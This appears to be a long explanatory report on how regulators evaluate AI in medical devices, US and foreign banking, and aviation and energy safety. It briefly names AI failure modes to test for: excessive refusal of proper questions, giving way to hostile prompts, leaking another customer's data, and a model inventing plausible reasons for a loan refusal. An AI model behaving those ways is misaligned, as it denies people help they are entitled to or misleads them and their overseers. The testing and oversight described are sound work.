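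The manufacturer would have to test "the final user-facing device, as configured and intended to be deployed", in the FDA's words as quoted by Innolitics. For the medicines assistant, this means the fine-tuned model and everything the hospital has built around it. If the hospital replaced its filter, the earlier results would no longer apply to the product, even though the model had not changed.

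The FDA lists ten elements of benchmarking, and a manufacturer would choose among them based on the product's use and risk. The last column applies each element to the hospital's assistant.

| Element | What testers would look for | Example for the medicines assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising danger and escalating | Delay in sending a worsening case to urgent care, false reassurance, needless alarm | A patient asking about ibuprofen mentions black stools |
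| Staying within scope | Giving way to hostile or emotional prompts, drifting in long chats, refusing proper questions | A patient pleads for a higher dose of a painkiller |
| Calibration and deferring to clinicians | False confidence where evidence is disputed or out of date | A medicine that came out after the model's training |
| Clinical knowledge | Errors on guidelines, interactions, contraindications and special groups of patients | A patient on a statin asks about grapefruit juice |
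| Gathering and analysing information | Missing follow-up questions, settling on an answer too early | "Is this safe with my blood-pressure tablet?", with no name given |
| Quantities and measurements | Errors in doses based on weight or kidney function, in units, or in spotting implausible values | A parent confuses milligrams with millilitres |
| Communication | Difficult wording, lack of empathy, coercion, encouragement to trust the machine too much | A patient does not understand "on an empty stomach" |
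| Robustness | Different answers when testers repeat or reword a question | The same question with the drug's name misspelt |
| Performance across groups | Worse answers for some ages, dialects, accents or levels of literacy | A question in a regional dialect |
| Agentic competence | Unsafe plans, unnoticed tool errors, irreversible steps without human approval | Relevant only if the assistant could, say, order a refill |

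The first three elements concern safety and need the closest attention after fine-tuning. Since the hospital's training data contained hardly any refusals, its model might score higher than the original on clinical knowledge but lower on calibration, and an average over all ten elements could hide the drop. The FDA also counts excessive refusal as a failure, so the hospital could not pass by making the assistant refuse every difficult question.

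The manufacturer would have to fix its methods and pass marks before testing. Experts would grade the answers against a written scheme based on clinical guidelines, and these graders should be independent of both the manufacturer and the model's developer. The FDA would require the same independence of a language model used as a grader, which implies that it might accept one. Innolitics has argued for automated grading since 2024 and welcomes this. It says that clinicians would still have to check a sample of the grader's decisions. That check matters because two models trained on similar text may make the same mistake about a drug.

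Test questions are also hard to choose. If a benchmark is public, a developer may have included it in the model's training data, perhaps unknowingly, so a high score could reflect memorized answers. A benchmark can also become so easy that every product passes, or contain questions unlike those real patients ask. Innolitics believes the FDA is open to shared benchmarks, which would let reviewers compare products but would also let every manufacturer prepare for the same test.

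Lenz's more basic criticism is that the FDA does not discuss how to write design requirements for a product whose outputs vary. Device makers normally derive pass marks from these requirements. For a thermometer, the requirement might be accuracy to a tenth of a degree. Writing one is much harder for an assistant that must explain side effects without frightening patients into stopping their tablets. Until manufacturers know how, they can run every test on the list and still not know what score is good enough.

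### Confirming the results in clinical conditions

Prepared questions leave out much of what happens in practice, such as a patient who gives up halfway through a long answer. The FDA therefore describes five forms of clinical confirmation, in rising order of rigour and of exposure for patients:

1. **Retrospective evaluation.** The manufacturer runs the device on inputs from real patients in the past. The hospital could feed in last year's questions to its pharmacists, leaving out those it used for fine-tuning. Artificial cases may fill gaps where real ones are scarce.
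2. **Shadow deployment.** The device receives live questions and the manufacturer records its answers, but nobody uses them in care. Patients still get their answers from a pharmacist.
3. **Standardised patient interactions.** Trained actors hold conversations with the device. One might play a man who mentions his chest pain only after several questions about antacids.
4. **Clinician adjudication.** Qualified clinicians judge how the device handled real cases, with or without knowing which answers came from it.
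5. **A prospective study.** The manufacturer follows patients who use the device, sometimes in a randomised trial with a comparison group.

Retrospective tests and shadow deployment put no patient at risk, but the tester never sees how a patient would have responded to the assistant's reply, because the patient in the record was talking to a pharmacist. Actors playing patients do respond to the assistant, but the manufacturer writes their parts and may not think of the cases that cause trouble. Only a prospective study can establish what patients do with the advice. The FDA might not require one for every device, and one would probably be excessive for the medicines assistant's simpler functions.

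Many questions have no single right answer, so the FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a clinical panel or with a median clinician. The second standard is easier to meet and perhaps more realistic, since patients don't usually have access to a panel. But a device that matches the median on average could still make rare mistakes that no pharmacist would make, and the manufacturer would need to count those separately. Lenz considers all five methods reasonable and notes precedents for them with other devices. The statistical requirements are unresolved, and the FDA itself asks what outcomes to measure and how many cases are enough. It also asks whether closer monitoring after release could make up for weaker evidence before it.

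### The argument over "competency"

By the 19 October deadline, the FDA had received more than 500 comments offering widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. One of the most detailed published responses is the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber's members include device manufacturers and model developers, so it has an interest in light regulation, but its objections are specific enough to assess on their merits.

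The Chamber supports using the two axes to plan tests and control risks, but not to decide a device's class or route, which existing law already governs. It wants the FDA to settle first whether a function is a device at all. It complains that manufacturers have no objective criteria for telling "non-directive" output from "action-directing" output, so two companies might place similar products differently. It also fears that if a small difference in wording brought a much heavier burden, manufacturers would design their products around that boundary rather than the risk. It disputes that a function is riskier simply because a patient uses it, since a tool that prepares questions for next month's appointment is very different from one that recommends changing a dose today.

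That last point is fair, but it doesn't help the medicines assistant much. No clinician stands between its answer and the patient.

The Chamber mainly objects to "competency" as a standard because it thinks the term implies that a system has something like a human's general ability. The concern is reasonable, because exam scores are a poorer guide to a language model's general ability than to a person's. The Chamber wants manufacturers to demonstrate performance on defined tasks under defined conditions, and to report where the system is reliable, where it is not and what remains uncertain.

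The two sides are closer in practice than their dispute over the word "competency" suggests. The FDA would choose its ten elements to suit the intended use, and several of them closely resemble tasks that the Chamber lists, such as gathering information from the patient and recognising when to escalate. But patients will also ask about things that aren't on a list of tasks, which is the problem that led the FDA to competency. The sensible course is to accept claims of good performance only for tested tasks, as the Chamber wants, and also to test what the product does when a conversation goes beyond them. The FDA's elements on scope and escalation cover that second kind of test.

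Other comments address who should be responsible for these devices. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing hospitals and doctors want technology companies to be accountable for the devices' safety and performance, because the makers are best placed to evaluate them. ATA Action, a telehealth lobby group, also wants manufacturers held accountable and asks for joint federal and state test programmes (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*). The argument for manufacturer accountability is strong when a hospital buys a finished product, but a hospital that builds its own from a downloaded open-weight model is itself the maker.

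Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. In the United States, doctors are licensed by the states, so a federal examination of clinical competence might overlap with the states' role.

### UpDoc: what the FDA cleared

On 23 December 2025, 85 days after receiving the application, the FDA cleared UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin. The published documents suggest that a manufacturer should be cautious about using UpDoc as a precedent, although commentators have described it as a language-model device that went through the 510(k) route.

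A clinician first enters a treatment plan through a website. The plan sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose target, the rule for adjusting the dose, and what to do if glucose goes too high or too low. The patient then reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken, by typing, through a connected glucose meter, or by speaking or chatting with a component called the UpDoc Agent. The software computes the next dose from the clinician's rule and sends it to the patient.

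The calculation is deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same dose. By default, the software changes a dose by no more than 20% at a time. If a patient reports a symptom that the plan doesn't mention, the software locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. It uses the conversation to collect information and deliver instructions, not to decide on the treatment.

An error in the conversation can still harm patients. Suppose a patient on 20 units says that her glucose is 110 and the software records 210. The rule would then be applied correctly to the wrong number and might raise the dose. The default limit would hold the increase to 4 units, which protects against a single error. It would protect less well against repeated errors, because three increases of 20% would take the dose to almost 35 units unless the clinician's maximum stopped it first.

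The manufacturer did not have to show in a trial that UpDoc improves patients' diabetes. It named the d-Nav System, an older insulin calculator into which patients type their readings, as its predicate, and the FDA (2025) agreed that the two were substantially equivalent. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc lists both "Non-Clinical Performance" and "Clinical Studies" as "Not applicable". The company reported in its own summary that it performed no clinical testing.

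The FDA did review software tests, cybersecurity tests and studies of whether representative patients and clinicians could use the device without dangerous mistakes, and found them all acceptable. But neither document gives an error rate for information that patients enter by voice or chat, or describes how the agent responds when a patient asks something unrelated to insulin, which is the kind of behaviour the August 2026 paper proposes that manufacturers benchmark.

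Neither document mentions a language model. Innolitics treats UpDoc as proof that a narrow, supervised language-model function can get 510(k) clearance, but months after the clearance the government's spokesperson said that the FDA had authorised no generative AI device. Both could be right if the FDA regards UpDoc as a dose calculator that takes its input through conversation. That reading fits UpDoc's classification as a Class II drug-dose calculator, under a regulation originally written for devices that predict lung function. The FDA has not explained the discrepancy.

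With the clearance, the FDA approved a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), a list of future changes that the company can make without a new application if they pass agreed tests. The decision summary refers to six categories of change but lists only five, and the company's summary also lists five. These cover default settings and definitions, new insulin products, further dosing features, the app's appearance and languages, and new ways to enter data. The company must pass every automated test and keep the dosing deterministic. Data from a new source must match manually entered values exactly, with no unit-conversion errors.

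The matching requirement would make a good test for any medical conversation tool, because it replaces the vague question of whether the software understands patients with a comparison of two numbers. The documents do not show whether the original voice entry had to meet this requirement. None of the five categories covers replacing or retraining whatever model conducts the conversation. Before doing either, the company would have to judge whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If it could, the company would need a new clearance.

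The FDA therefore authorised the sale of a prescription insulin calculator for a defined group of patients, along with a bounded set of changes. It did not certify a language model, endorse the agent's medical knowledge or find that patients do better with the app. The precedent is of little use to the medicines assistant, because the conversation is the product and has no fixed calculator behind it. But the hospital could use the same design for the assistant's riskiest function. Pharmacists could write a table of what to do about a missed dose of each drug, and the model would only identify the drug and the time of the last tablet. The hospital could then test the whole table and concentrate on measuring how often the model picks the wrong row.

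### The TEMPO pilot: use before authorisation

Some products can reach patients before the FDA has authorised them. In January 2026 the agency began taking applications for the Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) pilot. It works alongside ACCESS, an experiment in which Medicare makes recurring payments for managing chronic conditions. According to the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, manufacturers can ask the agency not to enforce certain requirements while they collect data from real use. These may include authorisation before sale and the federal research rules on informed consent and ethics review.

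The FDA expects to choose up to about ten manufacturers to take part in each of four areas: early heart, kidney and metabolic conditions, such as high blood pressure; more advanced ones, such as diabetes; chronic musculoskeletal pain; and depression or anxiety. The manufacturer must be based in the United States, and its device must not pose a potential for serious risk and must support outpatient care supervised by a clinician. The FDA also looks for evidence that the device is adequately safe, a plan for monitoring patients, and a timetable for a proper application. The concession applies only to care under ACCESS, so anyone selling the same device for the same purpose elsewhere still needs authorisation.

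Reuter (2026) reported in July, in *FDA names Dexcom as first participant in digital health pilot*, that Dexcom was the first company to join. The FDA's page about the pilot does not mention generative AI, but MedTech Dive reports that participants include generative products, such as Limbic's AI voice agent, which provides cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone. Limbic's case shows how much depends on the FDA's judgement of serious risk. People who seek help for depression sometimes mention suicide, and the agent's response to them involves the kind of escalation that the FDA wants to benchmark in future devices.

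Patients should at least know what they are using. Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2* explains that care organisations must obtain enhanced consent from patients who receive a device in the pilot. A hospital considering such a device should ask the manufacturer for the FDA's written statement of which requirements it is not enforcing, and for the interim reports on adverse events, which the agency suggests might come every six months. The FDA has agreed to let manufacturers selected for TEMPO gather evidence from patients who use their products, but those manufacturers have yet to show that the products are safe and effective.

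## Banking: what examiners ask when a bank uses a general-purpose model

A US bank can use a language model without asking permission, and no federal agency clears the product or certifies the model behind it. Examiners instead judge the bank's own controls. The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, do most of this work at the federal level. State agencies supervise the banks they charter.

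By June 2026 examiners from the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks to map their use of AI in riskier areas such as lending, identity checks and sanctions screening, according to three unnamed sources in The Daily Record (2026). They also asked about vendors and their subcontractors, client data, human oversight, "kill switches" and plans for failures. A bank could answer few of these questions with a certificate for the model, because they are about the bank.

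### Model validation since 2011

Banks relied on statistical models long before language models existed, and regulators worried about the consequences of model errors. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued joint guidance on the problem, usually called SR 11-7 after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. The FDIC adopted it in 2017. The guidance asked banks to validate their models, and three of its ideas became standard practice. A credit scorecard, which estimates how likely a borrower is to default, illustrates them most clearly.

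A validator checks conceptual soundness by asking whether the model's design makes sense. With a scorecard, the validator can read the list of variables, ask why income counts for more than years at the same address, and check that the data came from similar borrowers. A language model has no such list, and the bank can rarely see the training data. The validator can still examine what the bank has added, such as its standing instructions and the documents the model draws facts from.

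Outcomes analysis compares a model's output with what later happened. If a scorecard predicts that 2% of 10,000 borrowers will default, the bank expects about 200 defaults, and 320 would mean the model understates the risk. When a language model explains a late fee, no later event shows whether the explanation was right. The bank has to have staff grade a sample of answers instead, and two graders may disagree. The method works much better when the model has a narrow task, such as copying an applicant's income from a payslip, because someone can check the figure.

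The guidance also called for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who are independent of the model's builders, know enough to find its flaws and have the standing to get them fixed. A bank's validators are independent of an outside developer, but most trained in statistics and credit, and they cannot make the developer retrain its model. They can only make the bank restrict the model or stop using it.

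### The April 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve numbered SR 26-2 and the OCC issued as Bulletin 2026-13. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps all three ideas and puts more emphasis on matching effort to risk, so a bank may do little more than list and monitor a model it considers immaterial. When the theory behind a model is hard to assess, the agencies accept other evidence, such as benchmarks against other models.

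That flexibility would have suited language models, but a footnote excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions as well as produce answers) as "novel and rapidly evolving". Many uses, such as writing a paragraph about a late fee, would arguably have been outside the guidance anyway, because it defines a model as a complex method that turns data into "quantitative estimates".

The exclusion can apply to only part of a product. Suppose a language model reads an applicant's payslips and passes the income figure to a conventional scorecard. The guidance covers the scorecard but not the language model, even though a misread payslip would distort the score. A sensible validator would test the two together, because the guidance treats input quality as part of a model's risk.

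Under the footnote, each bank's own risk management and governance practices determine the controls for tools outside the guidance, so generative AI is not exempt from control.

The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and to smaller banks only if they are unusually exposed to model risk. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". This is a smaller change than it sounds, because rules the agencies adopted in 2021 already stop examiners from treating guidance as binding. The agencies can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to "unsafe or unsound practices", the legal term for conduct that endangers a bank.

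The agencies also promised to ask the public "in the near future" about banks' use of generative and agentic AI. The OCC's list of its 2026 bulletins contains no such request through 2 December, though the list skips one bulletin number in April.

### One assistant under the OCC's examiner framework

On 4 November, the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework its examiners can use. "Super Intelligence" is the US administration's name for AI. The OCC considers the framework most applicable to generative and agentic systems, which the April guidance excludes. Its sixteen components are grouped under purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance.

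The framework guides examiners and creates no new requirements for banks. The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it (Newsroom America, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use*, 2026). The framework's usual verb is "may", but a bank can still learn from it what an examiner is likely to ask.

Suppose a bank with $50 billion in assets buys access to a language model through an API and builds an assistant for its borrowers. The assistant answers questions about balances, fees and due dates, and can move a payment date by up to ten days.

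**Purpose.** According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, a bank may write down what a system is for, what it is not for, which data it can reach, what it can do and when a person must step in. This bank might write that the assistant sees only the logged-in customer's records and never predicts whether the bank will approve a loan. An examiner can compare the document with the assistant's actual permissions. The written purpose is misleading if the assistant's account on the bank's computers can change credit limits.

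The OCC suggests setting a use's risk tier by its possible consequences, how much agency the bank gives the system and how closely people oversee it, rather than by how advanced the technology is. In its example, a simple rule-based program that can initiate payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. Whether the bank can reverse a mistake also matters. The table applies this reasoning to the loan assistant and two variants, all of which could run on the same model.

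| What the assistant may do | What a mistake could cause | Can the bank undo it? | Human control that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft replies for staff to send | A wrong reply, if the employee misses the error | Easily, until someone sends the reply | An employee approves every reply |
| Answer borrowers and move payment dates | A missed payment, a fee, a mark on the borrower's credit record | Mostly, once someone notices | Staff monitor conversations and can switch the assistant off |
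| Recommend whether to grant a loan | An unlawful refusal or a bad loan | With difficulty, since the applicant may have gone elsewhere | A credit officer decides each case on the evidence |

The version that recommends loans raises another legal problem. Federal law requires a lender to give a refused applicant the specific reasons, but a language model can write a plausible reason that played no part in the decision. The bank should therefore take the reasons from the scorecard or the credit officer's record and use the model only to word them clearly. The OCC's framework states that AI does not change a bank's legal obligations, but AI may make a breach harder to detect.

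**Human control.** The framework distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves an output before anyone uses it, from a human "on the loop", who monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. For a busy assistant, the choice depends largely on the workload. If it handles 200,000 conversations a month and each check takes two minutes, checking them all would take about 6,700 hours a month, or the work of some 42 full-time employees. The bank would probably put people on the loop instead and have them approve only unusual requests.

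If the assistant handles 200,000 conversations a month and gives a seriously wrong due date in one of every 20,000, about ten customers a month would receive a wrong date. Reviewers who read 500 randomly chosen conversations a month would find one only about every 40 months. The OCC's framework mentions rare events of this kind as well as average performance. A better method here is to use ordinary software to compare every date the assistant gives with the date in the loan system.

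An examiner assessing vendor risk would want to know which version of the model the bank is running and how it learns of a change, because the developer can replace the model behind the API. The examiner would also ask where customers' data go and what happens if the service fails. Some of the answers depend on the contract the bank was able to negotiate, but the bank could also make its own arrangements, such as keeping an older version in reserve where the developer allows it or sending borrowers to its call centre.

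A bank that fine-tunes the model on past conversations takes on part of the developer's role. The April guidance recommends that banks document, justify and evaluate their adjustments to vendor models. The guidance does not formally apply to language models, but this advice is just as good for them.

How extensive, rigorous, frequent and independent the tests are may depend on how much is at stake. Testers should check that this assistant gives accurate fees and dates, but they should also try to obtain another customer's balance, plead for an extension it isn't allowed to grant, and ask it for a loan decision. They should repeat the tests when the developer updates the model. The framework doesn't set a pass mark, and how many conversations are enough is a separate statistical question.

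**Audit.** Under the agencies' April guidance, internal auditors check that a bank's model controls are rigorous and that staff follow them, but don't redo the validation. An auditor of the loan assistant might pick a complaint from March and try to reconstruct the conversation, including the model version, the standing instructions, the loan record the assistant consulted and the reply. If the bank kept only the reply, nobody can tell whether the developer's update or the bank's own instructions caused the problem. Keeping fuller records means storing more personal data, so the bank has to decide who may read them and when to delete them.

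Banks that find the OCC's suggestions too loose can turn to the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, which contains 230 control objectives. In *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*, the lawyers Mushahwar and Rippe (2026) urge institutions to implement these objectives "before the market wakes up". A checklist of that length at least makes a bank less likely to forget something.

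### State examiners and the rules on vendors

The OCC supervises only some American banks, while state agencies supervise about 79%, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). On 16 September 2026 the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, which represents these agencies, published its own AI framework, with questions examiners may ask, documents they may request and risk tiers. The framework also covers state-licensed financial firms that are not banks, according to the Conference's press release, carried by Targeted News Service. Many state-chartered banks are far below the $30 billion mark, so this framework could matter more to them than the federal guidance.

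Five days earlier, the federal agencies had proposed new guidance on third-party risk, the risk to a bank of relying on another company. It would replace guidance from 2023. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) describes a shift from detailed procedures towards material financial risks and breaches of the law. Examiners would give weight to a bank's "reasonable judgment" about its risks, and the bank would remain liable for what its vendors do when they carry out regulated banking work.

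Some of the changes suit language models. The agencies recognise that a newer vendor may be unable to share everything a bank asks for, and that the bank may decide other factors compensate. For example, a bank that cannot see a model's training data could run its own tests and tightly limit how it uses the model. Banks using the same model could also manage vendor risk through a consortium, so that each need not find the same faults separately.

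The proposed definition of a "higher-risk" relationship fits less well. As Morrison Foerster summarises it, a relationship is higher-risk if its disruption could cause a non-trivial breach of the law or material harm to the bank's finances. That describes a vendor whose service stops. A language model may do more harm by continuing to run after an update worsens its answers, and it is doubtful whether that counts as a disruption. The 2023 guidance calls for closer oversight of activities with a significant impact on customers, which would more easily cover the loan assistant, but the proposal drops that category.

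The agencies set a 16 November comment deadline, and the OCC announced an extension on 13 November. The 2023 guidance remains in place until the agencies issue a final version.

### The United Kingdom and Singapore

British regulators also supervise a bank's controls without certifying models. Their main statement on model risk is SS1/23, which the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published in 2023. It took effect in May 2024 and applies to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. Its definition of a model covers qualitative output as well as numbers, so a bank cannot leave out a language model merely because it produces text. The PRA expects independent validation and a named senior manager with overall responsibility for model risk.

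Since January 2025, UK regulators have also had powers over "critical third parties", suppliers that the Treasury designates because their failure could threaten the financial system. A model developer could in principle be designated if enough banks came to depend on it. These powers are meant to protect financial stability, so using them would not establish whether a particular model gives customers correct answers.

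Singapore has taken the most direct approach of the three. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions that explicitly cover generative AI and AI agents. Institutions would list their uses of AI and rate each one by its impact, complexity and how heavily they rely on it. They would then apply controls from development to retirement, including to models from outside suppliers. MAS proposed a 12-month transition after it issues the final guidelines. A bank there should check the final text and its dates before relying on details of the draft. Breaking MAS guidelines is not an offence, but how well an institution follows them can affect MAS's assessment of its risk, which gives them more force than the US agencies have claimed for SR 26-2.

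### The argument over the 2026 exclusion

Critics of SR 26-2 argue that it lacks guidance where banks most need it. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article, complains that bankers must work out for themselves how to govern AI, especially agents. It cites a finding by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT that US lawsuits related to generative AI rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard insurance policies leave large gaps. The percentage is less informative than it looks because hardly anyone was using generative AI in 2021, but the insurance gaps matter to a bank whose vendor has capped its own liability. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general have also raised the worry with Congress, and want Congress to move in the opposite direction from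 the agencies.

Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools to make sure AI systems operate safely. Campbell (2026) reports in *Bowman* that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wants lighter supervision of low-risk uses. Her position still allows strict control of the loan assistant, provided that someone classifies its risk correctly.

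The defenders are right that the bank remains responsible, whatever a footnote excludes. If the assistant gives a borrower the wrong due date and the bank then charges a late fee, the bank has to answer for it. But existing duties do not establish how much evidence a bank should have before it launches such a product. The 2011 guidance gave banks and examiners a shared idea of adequate validation, even if it was hard to apply to a language model. The OCC's November framework restores a shared list of questions but sets no standard for the answers. British and Singaporean regulators have not set one either, but they show that a regulator can apply general principles to a fast-changing technology without waiting for it to settle down.

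Examiners also have less leverage than they did. In August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC adopted new standards for warnings and enforcement, meant to focus examiners on material financial risks instead of process and documentation, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*. Until an assistant causes a loss, a thin test record or a missing log is mostly a process and documentation problem. In October the most senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee called on the agencies to scrap the limits, warning that they could obstruct oversight of growing AI risks, as Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports. The agencies could reply that examiners used to spend too much time on paperwork that protected nobody, and they may be partly right. Even so, an examiner's silence about an assistant is now weaker evidence that its controls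 work, and anyone relying on the assistant should ask to see the bank's own test results.

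## Critical services: aviation, energy and industrial control

Engineers in aviation, energy and heavy industry have to show that software is safe before anyone depends on it, because a failure can cause harm that can't be undone, such as a plane crash. They set a target for how rarely the system may fail, trace its requirements to tests, and put the evidence together in a safety case. Each of these steps is difficult with a foundation model.

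If the water in a steam boiler at a gas-fired power station falls too low, the metal tubes overheat and can burst. A trip system therefore cuts off the fuel when sensors detect too little water.

### How engineers approve safety software

Engineers set the reliability target for a safety function, such as a boiler's low-water trip, by working back from the harm it must prevent. Suppose the water would run dangerously low once in ten years, the boiler would burst each time without the trip, and the owner will tolerate one burst in 2,000 years. The trip may then fail no more than once in every 200 times it is needed. IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related control systems, sorts such targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs), and this trip would need SIL 2.

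| Level | Allowed failures, if the system rarely has to act | Allowed dangerous failures, if it acts often or all the time |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 demands | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million hours |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 demands | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million hours |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 demands | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million hours |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 demands | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion hours |

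Aviation regulators set a still stricter limit on failures that could destroy a large aeroplane, which must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Nobody calculates such a rate for the software alone, because software doesn't wear out at a measurable rate as a valve does. A programming mistake is present from the first day and causes a failure only when a particular input triggers it. Instead, the severity of a possible failure determines the software's level, and the level determines how much care its developers must take. Under DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, they must meet 71 objectives at Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, and 26 at Level D, where the effects would be minor. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) finds that graded levels like these help make evidence portable between products and organisations, and that AI agents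 are only at the start of that process.

The next step is traceability, which means linking each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. A requirement for the trip might be that the fuel valves close within one second once the water has been below a set mark for two seconds. Engineers also trace the code back to the requirements, and remove or justify any code that doesn't correspond to one.

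A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. For the boiler at this station, the main claim would be that the trip keeps bursts below one in 2,000 years. Narrower claims that the sensors detect low water, the logic is correct and the valves close would support it, and test reports and maintenance records would support those. An assessor looks for weaknesses, such as two supposedly independent sensors that share a pipe that could block. British regulators rely on safety cases for nuclear sites and for offshore oil platforms, where they became compulsory after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people in 1988.

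### Where a foundation model breaks each step

If a power station let a language model decide when to cut the fuel to a boiler, the model's error rate on a set of test cases would apply only to similar cases, and boilers become dangerous in unusual ones. Testing alone would also require an impractical number of trials to show that the rate was very low. Engineers address this for ordinary safety software by developing it carefully, but a station that downloads a model has no record of how carefully its developer built it, and the developer did not build it to shut down boilers.

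Traceability fails more completely, because nobody can identify which weights carry out a given requirement, such as closing a fuel valve. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) told Asian and Pacific regulators that the behaviour of learned systems may be "difficult to describe fully through flow-down of requirements". The usual check that tests have exercised all the code also becomes nearly worthless, because a neural network runs much the same multiplications for every input, so a single test covers most of them.

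The model's advice can be as hard to trace as its code. *Building Trust in the Skies* (2026) objects that a safety engineer cannot check where a language model's recommendation came from, and that the recommendation may not account for recent airworthiness directives, which require owners to fix dangerous faults. The paper treats this as a breach of DO-178C, which is a stretch, since that standard covers tracing software to its requirements, not advice to its sources. But the practical complaint is right, because mechanics shouldn't follow an instruction if they can't find its source.

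A safety case is more flexible, because its author can choose what to argue. The author may be able to prove that a boiler is safe even if the model is wrong, provided another device catches the errors, whereas there isn't adequate evidence to claim that the model will recognise every dangerous state of the boiler. That device might be a runtime monitor, a program that checks a system against fixed rules as it operates. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025) explores combining monitors with language models and argues that certification frameworks must accept evidence gathered during operation. It also warns that engineers cannot accept rules or predictions written by a language model at face value. A monitor with a subtly wrong rule would make the system seem safer than it is.

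### What Europe's aviation regulator proposes

EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It describes them as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness that respond to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. They cover evidence that the AI works, the role of the people who use it, and ethics.

EASA's proposal appears not to cover generative models. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and leaves reinforcement learning, hybrid approaches and generative models to a later extension. Waller's presentation for the agency, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, gives language models as an example of hybrid AI, so they would also be excluded as a hybrid approach.

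The proposal also covers only some divisions of labour between people and machines. EASA distinguishes four levels:

- **Level 0:** the AI gathers and analyses information in the background, with no link to a decision.
- **Level 1:** it helps a person who makes the decision.
- **Level 2:** it decides or acts automatically under human oversight.
- **Level 3:** it works with little or no human intervention at the time.

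The November proposal covers Levels 1 and 2. In June 2026 EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on AI, which adds Level 3, as well as reinforcement learning and symbolic AI (systems that reason from explicit knowledge). According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blogger's account of its opening chapters, the paper also explicitly covers large language models. It allows off-the-shelf models, but only under strict limits on how critical the function is. Like the FDA's discussion paper, it is not binding.

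EASA replaces traceability with "learning assurance". The applicant first declares the conditions in which the system will work, known as its operational design domain. For a camera that spots runways, these might include distance, light, rain and types of runway marking. The applicant must then show that the training data are correct and cover those conditions, and that the trained model works on examples it wasn't trained on. An assessor checks that an output occurred within the declared conditions instead of tracing it to a rule.

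This arrangement is reasonable for a camera but much harder to apply to a language model, because nobody knows how to list the sentences a pilot might type, and the developer chose the training data for many other purposes. An applicant could restrict the input to menus and standard phrases, but would then lose much of the reason for using a language model.

The concept paper would also give some credit for accidents that AI prevents. mefby reports that a system that makes operations safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, except where failure would be catastrophic. The principle is fair, since a regulator who considers only the harm a new system might cause will reject some systems that would save lives. But the applicant needs evidence of the benefit before the system enters service. EASA would let applicants gather some of it through "shadow operations", much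 like the shadow deployment that the FDA describes for medical devices.

Aviation may adopt language models for office work sooner than for use on aircraft. EASA suggests in its paper for Asian and Pacific regulators that a tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. An engineer could therefore have a model draft a compliance document and then check every line, though the checking would take up much of the time saved.

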